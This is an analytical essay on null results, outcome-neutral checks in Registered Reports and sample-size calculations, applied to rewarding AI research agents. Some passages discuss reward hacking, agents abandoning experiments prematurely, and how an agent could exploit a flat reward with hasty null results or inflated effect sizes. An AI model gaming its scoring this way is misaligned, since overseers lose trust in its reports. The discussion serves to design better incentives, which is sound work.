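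Human reviewers can be generous to a null result too, at least where the venue has asked for one. The best-known example is a paper by The AI Scientist-v2 that passed the first round of peer review for the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Clune confirms that the paper reported a negative result and that this suited the workshop. Sakana AI, which led the project, says in its announcement *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the workshop encourages researchers to study negative outcomes, and defends the choice on the ground that science needs somewhere to publish them.

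The system had added a penalty during training that discouraged a neural network's representation of its input from changing much between one step and the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, in this case arithmetic expressions. The network did not improve significantly, and sometimes it got worse. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three reviewers gave the system's paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 and praised it for presenting an informative negative result.

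Yamada and colleagues then examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. This is a serious fault in a study of new combinations, because a network can get a familiar expression right if it has memorized it. Suppose that 57% of the test expressions had appeared in training, and that the penalty raised accuracy by five points on new expressions but made no difference to familiar ones. Overall accuracy would then rise by only about two points (0.43 × 5), which a study could easily miss. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the penalty may well be useless, but the experiment was a poor test of it.

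Yamada and colleagues also found an unclear description of which part of the network the penalty applied to, a misread graph, and a claim about two types of network that the paper's own figure contradicted. One network scored 100%, mainly because the task was too easy. They still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop, though not good enough for the main conference.

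This paper is weak evidence about how often such things happen. The team chose three ideas from about forty, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Reviewers rejected two of the three. Sakana AI notes that the organisers could still have rejected the successful paper at a later stage, but the team withdrew it before then, as agreed. The workshop also invited negative results, and the team had given the system that theme, so the review was not result-blind. The paper does show that three human reviewers can praise a null result from an experiment with a serious fault.

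Other AI graders have been much stricter about thin evidence. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations never recommended accepting a draft, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of the system's first version, found that its built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system produced, often because the research relied on one small dataset. But the reviewer overlooked flawed experimental results.

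It makes sense that a grader would catch the small dataset and miss the flawed result. Authors normally report how much data they used, so a grader can object that it was too little. They don't report that the test data overlapped with the training data, or that a script loaded the wrong model, because an author who knew this would have fixed or hidden it. A grader that reads only the manuscript is therefore more likely to reward a null result from a broken experiment than from a small one.

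### How far have these findings aged?

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. ResearchArena appeared in May 2026 and the shadow evaluations in August. Even then, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

Agents have improved quickly since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In a November 2026 report on abilities relevant to AI research and development, it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks was also double its March figure.

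The table's rates of underpowered papers may therefore not apply to today's agents. Kimi Code's 82.1%, in particular, describes one model from early 2026. Faults such as crashed runs and abandoned experiments have probably become less common, because avoiding them depends on the kind of engineering that METR and OpenAI have seen improve.

It is less certain whether agents have become better at deciding how much evidence a conclusion needs. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 could do the engineering but still gave up on good ideas after small tests. Kirgis and colleagues had run both questions earlier with the model's extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on improved the writing and literature search, but the agents still made the same research mistakes. METR does report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so judgment may be improving too. Tasks with checkable answers can't settle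 this, because an agent that stops too early on one finds out that its answer is wrong, but it gets no such signal when it accepts a null result too soon on an open research question.

### Does a result-blind reward cause weak experiments?

These studies cannot show whether a flat reward weakens an agent's incentive to be careful, because none of them trained an agent or compared the effects of different rewards. They tested finished commercial models or, in the case of The AI Scientist-v2, a system built from them. The companies had already trained those models with their own rewards, which the studies do not describe.

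The shadow evaluations show that agents can run weak experiments even without a result-blind reward. Kirgis and colleagues asked agents for a paper good enough for a top conference and told them the review criteria. The agents produced premature null results even though these were a bad way to meet that standard, as the agents' own reviewers kept telling them. Something other than the reward must have contributed, perhaps poor judgment, habits from earlier training or the requirement to hand in a paper.

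Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result came close to reward hacking. The team disagreed because, for this experiment, it had defined reward hacking as deceiving the grader with a marketable claim that the evidence did not support. That definition suits a reward for discoveries, but if an agent received full marks for any completed study, a hasty null result would be the easiest way to exploit the scoring and would require no deception.

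A developer could test the causal claim directly by training two copies of the same model, giving one a point for each supported hypothesis and the other a point for each completed study, whatever the result. Both would work on questions she already knew the answers to, such as which training methods improve accuracy in a set where half raise it by five percentage points. She could then compare how much data each copy collected, how often it checked its code, and how often it missed a real gain. She would also need to take the same measurements before training, because a model that already runs weak experiments could keep doing so under either reward.

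Such an experiment would need enough data. Suppose 41% of one copy's papers were underpowered, the rate ResearchArena found for Codex, and the result-blind reward raised this to 61% in the other copy. With 39 papers from each copy, the number each agent wrote for ResearchArena, the developer would detect this large difference only about 44% of the time, so finding no difference would not show that the reward was harmless.

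## What do Registered Reports require besides a sound plan?

Registered Reports also set a condition on the quality of the data, because a researcher can follow an approved plan exactly and still run a broken experiment. For example, the marking script might reject correct answers even though the plan for testing method B is sound.

PCI Registered Reports has one of the fullest versions of this rule. It is a branch of Peer Community In, a non-profit organisation run by researchers, and it reviews Registered Reports from every field. Some journals have promised to publish the papers it recommends without further review. At Stage 1, reviewers assess whether the plan includes enough "outcome-neutral conditions" to ensure that the results can answer the research question (criterion 1E). At Stage 2, they assess whether the finished study met those conditions (criterion 2A).

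Several kinds of test qualify, including checks for floor and ceiling effects, positive controls and manipulation checks. Floor and ceiling effects occur when scores are too low or too high to reveal a difference. If the old model already answered 98% of the questions correctly, method B could not add five points. If it scored 25% on four-option questions, it would probably be guessing, and the questions might be too hard to show any improvement. PCI Registered Reports treats positive controls and manipulation checks as the same thing, but it helps to separate them. A manipulation check tests whether the treatment was delivered, and a positive control tests whether the study can detect an effect known to exist.

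In a purely observational study, researchers can take a parallel measurement that should reproduce an established fact. PCI Registered Reports' favourite example of a positive control is a study published in 1993 that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the spacecraft's instruments could not find life here, their failure to find it on another planet would mean little.

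PCI Registered Reports accepts that some designs allow no such test. For example, a historian with one surviving set of records may have no known fact to reproduce from them. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to ask whether the authors have explained why a check is infeasible or unnecessary, and whether the design is otherwise well controlled. This exemption would rarely apply to method B, because a researcher can rerun software, inspect its files and test it on cases with known answers.

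Criterion 2A concerns the quality of the data, not how clear the answer is. Reviewers judge the planned sample size at Stage 1, and PCI Registered Reports will not reject a finished study for having ambiguous evidence.

### What makes a check outcome-neutral?

PCI Registered Reports calls a check outcome-neutral if the researchers design it before they know the results and it is independent of the main hypotheses. The second requirement can be made more precise. Take an experiment in a fixed condition, either sound or broken in some particular way. A check is neutral if it has the same chance of passing whether the hypothesis is true or false:

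P(pass | condition, hypothesis true) = P(pass | condition, hypothesis false)

A neutral check is fair, but it is useful only if it also passes more often when the experiment is sound than when it is broken. The table gives the chance of passing for four possible checks on method B, assuming 1,700 questions per model and an old model whose true accuracy is 70%.

| Check | Sound study, B adds five points | Sound study, B does nothing | Old model loaded twice | Script rejects a tenth of correct answers |
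|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's model scores at least 73% | 97% | 0.3% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| The script finishes without an error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two model files differ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The old model scores 67–73% on a separate set of 1,700 questions | 99% | 99% | 99% | Under 0.1% |

If a journal required B's model to score at least 73% as a check that the training worked, it would bring back publication bias. Even a sound study would almost always fail this check if B had no effect, so the journal would publish the successes and reject the null results.

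A less obvious version of the same mistake is to require that B's model make fewer errors on its training data than the old model. If B is useless, the two models will probably make about the same number of errors, and the study will fail this requirement. It would be better to check in the log that the program ran B's training steps.

Whether a check is neutral also depends on the research question. Suppose B is meant to improve accuracy by making the model write longer reasoning. A check that the answers are longer is neutral if the researcher wants to know whether longer reasoning improves accuracy, but not if she wants to know whether B makes the reasoning longer.

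Checking that the script finishes without an error is outcome-neutral but nearly worthless, since both broken experiments would pass too. A positive control can have the same weakness if the known effect is too large. For example, the researcher could show that her study detects the 45-point gap between the old model and one that guesses among four options. Even the comparison with 100 questions per model, which usually misses a five-point gain, would pass that check almost every time. PCI Registered Reports' definition of outcome-neutral allows checks like these, so reviewers have to exclude them by deciding that the planned checks are not "sufficient".

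#### Checks chosen after seeing the data

A check that would be neutral if chosen in advance can become biased if the researcher chooses it after seeing the result. Suppose B is useless, and she looks for faults only when she finds no significant difference. She tries ten independent checks, each of which a sound study has a 5% chance of failing. At least one check will fail after about 40% of null results, so she can discard the study and run it again. If she repeats this until she accepts a result, her chance of ending with a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%.

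Reviewers may scrutinize methods more closely when results fail to support the hypothesis, as PCI Registered Reports notes in its *Guide for Recommenders*, written for the people who act as its editors. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a case from a large project that used Registered Reports to repeat cancer experiments. The team could not obtain all the original cell lines for a study of Ewing's sarcoma, so it proposed using other cell lines from the same cancer. The reviewers raised no concern. When the drug under test had no significant effect, they suggested that the different cells were the reason and asked the team to call the result "inconclusive". The team discussed that possibility in its paper but refused to use the label, because nobody had tested whether the cells made a difference.

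Some late objections are correct. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist-v2's experiment only after the system had written its paper. Reviewers normally can't reject a Registered Report over a late objection, but PCI Registered Reports makes an exception in rare cases where everyone, including the authors, agrees that they missed a serious flaw.

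A drawback of this protection is that a fault nobody foresaw may not prevent publication. The *Guide for Recommenders* mentions a reviewer who had approved a plan at Stage 1 but wanted to reject the finished paper for a flaw in the methods that everyone had missed. The authors disagreed, and described and rebutted the criticism in their discussion. The same rule would reward research agents for any experiment whose faults fell outside the planned checks, unless those faults also broke the approved plan.

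#### Checks that share a cause with the main result

A check should use the same equipment as the main test. If the researcher marks them with different scripts, the check won't reveal a formatting fault in the main script. But the same chance variation should not affect both results, which can happen if she calculates them from the same answers.

Suppose she requires the old model to score at least 70%, its usual accuracy, on the 1,700 questions in the main comparison. The old model's score does not depend on B, so the check is independent of the hypothesis. But the score will fall below 70% by chance in about half of all sound studies, and in the studies that pass, it will be about 0.9 points too high on average. A true gain of five points will then look like 4.1 on average, and a useless method B will appear slightly harmful.

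This check meets the rule of PCI Registered Reports, which requires independence from the main hypotheses. *Registered Reports Q&A for Editors* requires independence from the primary outcome measures, which would exclude the check because the old model's score is half of the main comparison. Chambers and Tzavella require both kinds of independence, which is the safest rule. For method B, the researcher could meet it by testing the old model on separate questions and marking the answers with the same script, as in the last row of the table.

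None of the four checks in the table is enough alone. Of the two faults, comparing the model files catches only the old model being loaded twice, and testing the old model on separate questions catches only the faulty marking script. Used together, they would catch both faults and pass about 99% of sound studies, whatever B does.

### What should happen when a study fails a check?

In 2014, Chambers and colleagues set strict rules at *AIMS Neuroscience*. The journal would not grant in-principle acceptance to a plan without outcome-neutral conditions, and it would refuse any finished study that failed a critical check.

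PCI Registered Reports is more lenient. The *Guide for Recommenders* calls a failed check a justifiable reason for rejection, but leaves the decision to the reviewers and the recommender (its equivalent of an editor). In the most extreme case, they would reject a study because the failure prevents it from answering any part of the question and is almost certainly due to poor methods. They might accept a study if other evidence, such as a backup test, shows that the researchers ran it well, or if the failure affects only some of its questions. The check may also have been wrong. If a supposedly reliable effect fails to appear in an experiment that otherwise worked, other researchers who use that effect as a positive control ought to know.

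The main argument for leniency is that sound studies sometimes fail checks by chance. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to ask whether positive controls that rely on a statistical test meet the journal's minimum power, if it has one. But a control with 90% power fails in one sound study out of ten. If a study must pass three such independent controls, about 27% of sound studies will fail. Failing would be harsh on a researcher who had done everything right, and it would give her a reason to propose fewer or easier checks next time.

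A backup control makes sound studies less likely to fail. If a study needs to pass only one of two independent controls, each with 90% power, just 1% of sound studies will fail. But a backup also lets more broken studies pass. If a broken study has a 5% chance of passing each control by luck, its chance of passing at least one is almost 10%.

The strict rule leaves less room for argument. At Stage 2, the people who judge how serious a failure is know whether the study supported its hypothesis. An editor disappointed by a null result may consider a failed check more serious than she would have if the result had been exciting. PCI Registered Reports forbids its recommenders to reject a study because of its main result, but they still know the result when they judge the failure. The strict rule also gives researchers a stronger reason to take care, since they can't persuade an editor to excuse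 a failure.

The strict policy applies only to "critical" tests, so under either policy someone has to decide which failures are serious. The important difference is when they decide. If the researcher and reviewers list the critical checks at Stage 1, they decide without knowing the result. They could also agree in advance on which backup tests count and when a researcher may repeat a failed check. This would keep most of the benefits of leniency without leaving these choices to someone who has seen the outcome.

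In its guidance, the *Journal of Consumer Research* asks authors at Stage 1 to define the conditions for a valid test, explain how they will tell an uninformative null result from an informative one, and plan for conditions that the study may not meet. At Stage 2, reviewers first consider whether the study met those conditions.

Editors can respond to a failure without rejecting the paper. *A Method to Increase the Credibility of Published Results* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) introduced 15 Registered Reports that repeated well-known studies in social psychology. Two samples fell far short of the approved size, and the editors required more data before accepting the papers.

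In one experiment from the cancer project, the team gave mice cancer cells that it had made to glow, and planned to start treatment once the glow reached a set level. The glow never reached that level, although the mice were getting sick. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and then tested the drug. It published both the failed attempt and the successful one.

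In the other experiment, the team wanted to test a claim that killing certain blood-vessel cells makes brain tumors shrink. This required cancer cells carrying a gene that would make the vessel cells vulnerable. The team planned to put the cancer cells into mice only if at least 80% of the cells had an active copy of the gene. After several attempts with new materials and advice from the original researchers, it still could not reach 80% and stopped because of the cost. The 80% rule was a neutral manipulation check, since whether the cells carry an active gene does not depend on whether killing vessel cells shrinks tumors. If the team had gone ahead and found no shrinkage, it might have reported evidence against a claim it had not tested. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* therefore treats the original claim as untested rather than refuted.

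The strict rule would usually be less of a burden for an AI research agent testing method B than for a biologist. Correcting a file path and marking the answers again takes little time, while the cancer project's experiments took 90 weeks on average. Retraining a large model would take much longer than correcting a path, so some case for leniency remains.

### How often do studies fail their checks?

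There are few data on this, but failure at Stage 2 seems to be a rare reason for rejection. Chambers and Tzavella reported a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero at three journals where Chambers edits Registered Reports: *Cortex*, the *European Journal of Neuroscience* and *Royal Society Open Science*. The journal *eLife* accepted 17 of the 18 finished replication studies that the cancer project submitted to it.

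A rejection rate of zero could mean that the checks work well, because researchers who know they must pass take more care. It could also mean that the checks are too easy, that editors excuse failures, or that researchers whose studies fail never submit them. The cancer project supports the last explanation to some extent. It had 87 experiments in its approved plans, started 76 and finished 50. Most of its losses therefore came before Stage 2, so a journal's rejection rate at that stage would not include them. Not all of these losses were due to failed checks, and the project's experiments were unusually difficult, with only 25 of the 87 needing no changes to the approved procedure.

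Some researchers submit plans without quality checks and give no good reason for leaving them out. The journal *Global Environmental Psychology* lists this among the top reasons for rejecting plans before review, but it does not report how many plans have this problem.

A related condition is that researchers follow the plan, and the evidence suggests they often don't. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports on a study by the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team, who examined 92 published papers that used electroencephalography to record brain activity and were based on preregistered studies or Registered Reports. Only 15 fully followed their plans, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson does not suspect fraud, and thinks that busy researchers probably give little priority to reporting small changes. The figures combine Registered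 Reports with ordinary preregistration, so they don't measure how well journals enforce the plans they approve. But they are a reason not to assume that researchers will meet a written condition, or that someone will notice if they don't.

### Do Registered Reports lead to better research?

The most direct comparison found that Registered Reports were better than other papers, which is evidence that guaranteed publication doesn't make researchers careless. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to assess 29 published Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers from psychology and neuroscience. About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead author as one of the Registered Reports. The rest were on a similar topic and had appeared in the same journal at around the same time.

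In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), each reviewer read one Registered Report and one matching paper, in random order. They read each paper in stages to judge the plan before seeing the results. After reading the introduction and methods of the paper's last study, they rated it on eight criteria, such as the rigor of the methods and the novelty of the question. They then read the results and discussion and rated seven more, including the rigor of the analysis. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four ratings, including one for overall quality.

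The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The advantage was largest for qualities such as the rigor of the methods and analysis, but for novelty it was small enough to be due to chance. According to Chambers and Tzavella, the results held even among reviewers who said they were sceptical or neutral about the format.

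This is good evidence that a promise of publication does not ruin research when it comes with the format's other conditions. It is weaker evidence that the format improves research, because studies were not randomly assigned to it. More careful researchers may choose Registered Reports. Comparing papers by the same lead author only partly addresses this problem, since lead authors may save their best-planned studies for the format. Reviewers may also have recognised some Registered Reports, because Soderberg and colleagues could only partly hide the format. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports, although they acknowledged these limits and called for a randomised trial.

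The study is also limited as a guide to designing rewards for AI agents because the reviewers rated only the papers, which would rarely reveal a wrong file path. The ratings also cover the whole format, including expert advice on the plan, so they do not show how much the quality checks contributed. A developer who copied the promise of a reward and the checks, but not the expert review at Stage 1, could not count on the same benefit.

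Trying to reproduce a paper's results from its own data and code comes closer to testing care. Chambers and Tzavella cite a study that tried this with 35 psychology Registered Reports and succeeded for 57% of them, compared with 31% in an earlier study of ordinary articles. The difference is encouraging, but it comes from two separate studies and might reflect better sharing of code as much as better research. Other researchers still could not reproduce the results of more than four in ten Registered Reports, even with a reviewed plan and public data.

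Better evidence may come from randomised trials of a related policy called Registered Revisions, in which a journal judges the plan for additional work on a paper before the authors have the new results. In *The Registered Revisions Project* (Center for Open Science), each participating journal runs its own trial. There is still little research on how reviewers and editors apply the rules of Registered Reports. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a conference presentation reviewing evidence from psychology, found signs of better methods and reporting. It called for more research on the review process, since the benefits may depend on how well reviewers and editors carry it out.

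## How much data does a null result need?

In a Registered Report, the researcher sets the size of the study at Stage 1. She states the smallest effect she wants to detect and calculates how much data would give her a good chance of detecting it. For a five-point gain from method B, she needs about 1,250 questions per model for 80% power and about 1,670 for 90%. These figures assume that each model answers its own random set of questions and that accuracy does not vary between training runs. The study can be smaller if both models answer the same questions, but it may need to be far larger if accuracy does vary between runs.

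### Calculating the sample size

Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If a model's true accuracy is p, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n questions is p(1 − p)/n. When the two models answer separate questions, the variances of their averages add up. The standard error of the gap, roughly the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is therefore

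SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With accuracies of 70% and 75%, the sum in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975. For 100 questions per model, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points.

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose that B really adds δ. The measured gap comes out above δ half the time and below it half the time, so a study in which δ equals exactly 1.96 standard errors has only 50% power. To reach 80%, δ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and to reach 90%, a further 1.28. Writing z for this extra distance, the researcher needs δ = (1.96 + z) × SE. Solving for n gives

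n = (1.96 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

For 90% power this is 3.24² × 0.3975 / 0.05², or about 1,670 questions. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives surgeons a slightly more exact version of this formula, which changes the answer by about three questions. One of its examples is a trial of two kinds of heart bypass surgery. The trial needed 1,464 patients per group for 90% power to detect a fall in deaths from 25% to 20%, also a five-point difference.

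If the size of the study is already fixed, the researcher can work backwards to its power. The formula, as *Optimal trial design selection* gives it, is

Power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 questions per model, δ/SE is 0.79 and the power is about 12%.

If the five-point gain had even odds of existing before the experiment, the chance that it exists after a null result is (1 − power) / (1 − power + 0.95). That is 48% at 12% power, 17% at 80% and just under 10% at 90%. If she was instead 80% sure at the start that B worked, a null result at 90% power should still leave her about 30% sure.

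### The smallest effect of interest

The required sample depends heavily on δ. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

| Gain over an accuracy of 70% | Questions per model, 80% power | Questions per model, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32,600 | 43,700 |
| 2.5 points | 5,140 | 6,880 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 1,670 |
| 10 points | 290 | 390 |
| 16 points | 100 | 140 |

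The last row shows how to abuse the calculation. A researcher who wants to ask only 100 questions can write in her plan that she expects a gain of 16 points, and correctly report 80% power. Less blatantly, she could plan for a gain of ten points. With 390 questions, she would then have 90% power to detect that gain, but only 35% power to detect a gain of five.

She may even be able to cite evidence for the larger figure, because publication bias inflates published effects. PCI Registered Reports therefore tells authors to base the calculation on the lowest available or meaningful estimate.

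The smallest effect of interest is the smallest effect that would matter to whoever uses the result. Statistics can't supply it. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes how researchers chose one for back pain, which patients rate by marking a line 100 mm long. Patients start to say they feel slightly better, instead of the same, at a difference of 9 mm. For method B, the smallest effect of interest might depend on costs. If a developer could gain three points by spending the same money on more training data, she would not be interested in a gain of two points from B.

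Often nobody has a good reason to pick a particular effect size as the smallest that matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists in this position use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect reliably. This is honest as long as they state the number, since readers can then see how little a small study rules out. But an AI research agent that receives the same reward for every adequately powered study could make any study adequate by naming a larger effect, so someone else should set the effect size.

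### Journals' power requirements

By convention, researchers aim for 80% or 90% power. *BMC Biology* requires at least 90% for every planned test in a Registered Report. PCI Registered Reports sets no minimum, because standards of evidence differ too much between fields. It may still reject a plan as too weak, and it warns authors that journals publishing its recommended papers may be stricter.

Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more questions and halves the chance of missing a real effect. That seems worthwhile when an extra question costs a fraction of a cent, but it may not be for a study of a rare disease, where a fixed minimum could rule out research altogether. Hickey and colleagues note that some methodologists accept underpowered trials because others can later combine the results, provided that the researchers are completely open about the limits and guard against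 bias.

A fixed minimum for power is easier to enforce than a reviewer's judgment, but it achieves little if authors can choose any effect size. A plan with 90% power to detect a 16-point gain needs only about 140 questions per model. *BMC Biology* and PCI Registered Reports both address this by requiring authors to use the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect. Reviewers still have to decide what counts as meaningful.

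### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Good power makes null results more informative on average, but it doesn't turn a non-significant difference into evidence of no effect. Suppose the researcher asks 1,670 questions per model and B scores 2.7 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with the full five-point gain, and B looks more likely to help than to hurt.

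Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, and estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had failed to find it. None of the 599 stated a smallest effect of interest, so readers could not tell which effects the researchers would have considered too small to matter.

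Equivalence testing is designed for this problem. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can reject effects that are large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. For method B it would work as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the researcher sets the bounds at −5 and +5 points.
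2. She tests the hypothesis that B adds at least five points, and rejects it if the measured gain is more than 1.645 standard errors below +5.
3. She tests the hypothesis that B costs at least five points, and rejects it if the measured gain is more than 1.645 standard errors above −5.
4. If she can reject both, she concludes that the methods are equivalent to within five points.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. If B really adds exactly five points, she will wrongly declare equivalence about 5% of the time.

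Assuming that B does nothing, the sample size per model is n = (1.645 + z)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ², where Δ is the bound. For 90% power, z is 1.645 instead of 1.28, because the study has to pass both tests and the 10% chance of failure is split between them. With p = 0.70 and Δ = 0.05, she needs about 1,820 questions per model. If she only wants to rule out a five-point gain and doesn't care whether B does harm, she can drop the test in step 3 and use about 1,440.

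Lakens explains that combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. In the table, the standard error is 1.52 points with 1,820 questions per model and 0.65 points with 10,000.

| Measured gain | Questions per model | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,820 | −1.5 to 3.5 | −2.0 to 4.0 | Any effect is smaller than five points |
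| 4 points | 1,820 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 | B helps, perhaps by five points or more |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.7 to 3.3 | B helps, but by less than five points |
| 2.7 points | 1,820 | 0.2 to 5.2 | −0.3 to 5.7 | Unresolved |

With fewer than about 455 questions per model, the researcher can't show equivalence even if the two scores are identical, because the 90% interval is wider than the space between the bounds. The study with 100 questions therefore fails without anyone having to judge whether it was big enough. The figure of 1,820 assumes that B has no effect. If B really adds 2.5 points, a study of that size will show equivalence only about half the time.

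*Null regions* (Smiley, Glazier and Shoda, 2023) shows that the same reasoning covers several other tests. In each, the researcher chooses the values she wants to rule out and checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely outside them. For example, to claim that B is worth using, she could require the whole interval to lie above five points. This would hold positive results to the same standard as null ones, but it would take far more data than showing that B has any effect.

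### Bayes factors and a maximum sample size

A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the results are six times more probable if B does nothing than if it adds five points. The Bayes factor is then 6 in favor of no effect, and someone who started from even odds should give B one chance in seven of adding five points. If the two models get the same score on 100 questions each, the Bayes factor is only about 1.3. They would need to get the same score on about 600 questions each for it to reach 6.

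*BMC Biology* accepts this approach if the authors guarantee to keep collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches 6 in either direction. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* explains that researchers can check the result as often as they like without a correction. Ordinary significance tests do need a correction, because someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

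Stopping early saves a lot of data. If B does nothing, the researcher would reach one of the two thresholds after a little over 400 questions per model on average. But a threshold of 6 is lenient, since about one study in seven would stop with misleading evidence that B works. A threshold of 10 reduces that to about one in eleven, but the researcher would then need about 620 questions per model on average.

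Some studies would run for much longer, so researchers usually set a maximum sample size. *BMC Biology* allows one only if an inconclusive result at that size would still be an important message for the field. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, a Registered Report on brain scans of different age groups, used between 20 and 60 people per group and a threshold of 6. In its simulations, the design had a 61% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect before reaching the maximum. That is well below the usual standard for power, although brain scans are expensive.

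A study's chance of confirming a true null deserves the same attention. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* set its maximum at 95 participants after simulating 10,000 studies. When there was no effect, 86% of the simulated studies correctly found evidence of its absence, but only 58% reached the planned threshold of 10, while the other 28% reached a weaker threshold of 3.

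The 16-point trick also works with Bayes factors. The researcher has to say what her hypothesis predicts, and she could say that any gain from 0 to 30 points is equally likely. This puts most of the weight on large gains, so finding no gain counts more strongly against her hypothesis. If the models get equal scores on 100 questions each, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect rises from 1.3 to 3.7, and she would need only about 260 questions to reach 6. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to specify this prediction in advance. That prevents them from changing it later, but reviewers still have to notice when it is too vague.

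### Using the same questions for both models

An experiment comparing two language models can often use fewer questions, because both models can answer the same ones. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so comparing them question by question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the measured gap. If the models' errors were unrelated, models with accuracies of 70% and 75% would differ in this way on 40% of questions.

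Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many tests, the variance of the difference between two models on a question is about p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. In the example, the two models would then disagree on about 21% of questions. Replacing 0.3975 with 0.21 in the formula would reduce the number of questions needed for 90% power from 1,670 to about 880.

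Some of the remaining noise comes from the models themselves, since a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, includes this in the sample-size formula:

n = (1.96 + z)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's repeated answers to a question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers the researcher collects per question. Asking each question several times shrinks the last two terms but does not change ω². In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with 80% power if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

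Wang found that this answer noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher ignores the pairing. Using the pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4.

Repeated answers do not count as new questions, and several questions about the same text do not count as fully independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 for Anthropic models by treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

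*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had a more severe case of this problem. It tested AI models on 36 code-editing tasks, with 13 repetitions of each. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. This divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At worst, 468 comparisons carried about as much information as 38 independent ones. The paper concludes that adding tasks, not repetitions, would have raised its power. For one model, it could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points.

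*evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates how many questions a comparison needs for 80% power and can allow for correlation between the models' answers. But the calculation is unreliable if it leaves out important sources of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which one language model grades another. Researchers often ignore that a different grader, or different wording of its instructions, would give different scores. As they add data, their confidence intervals shrink around an estimate that still contains this error, so the intervals become less likely to include the true value.

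### Variation between training runs

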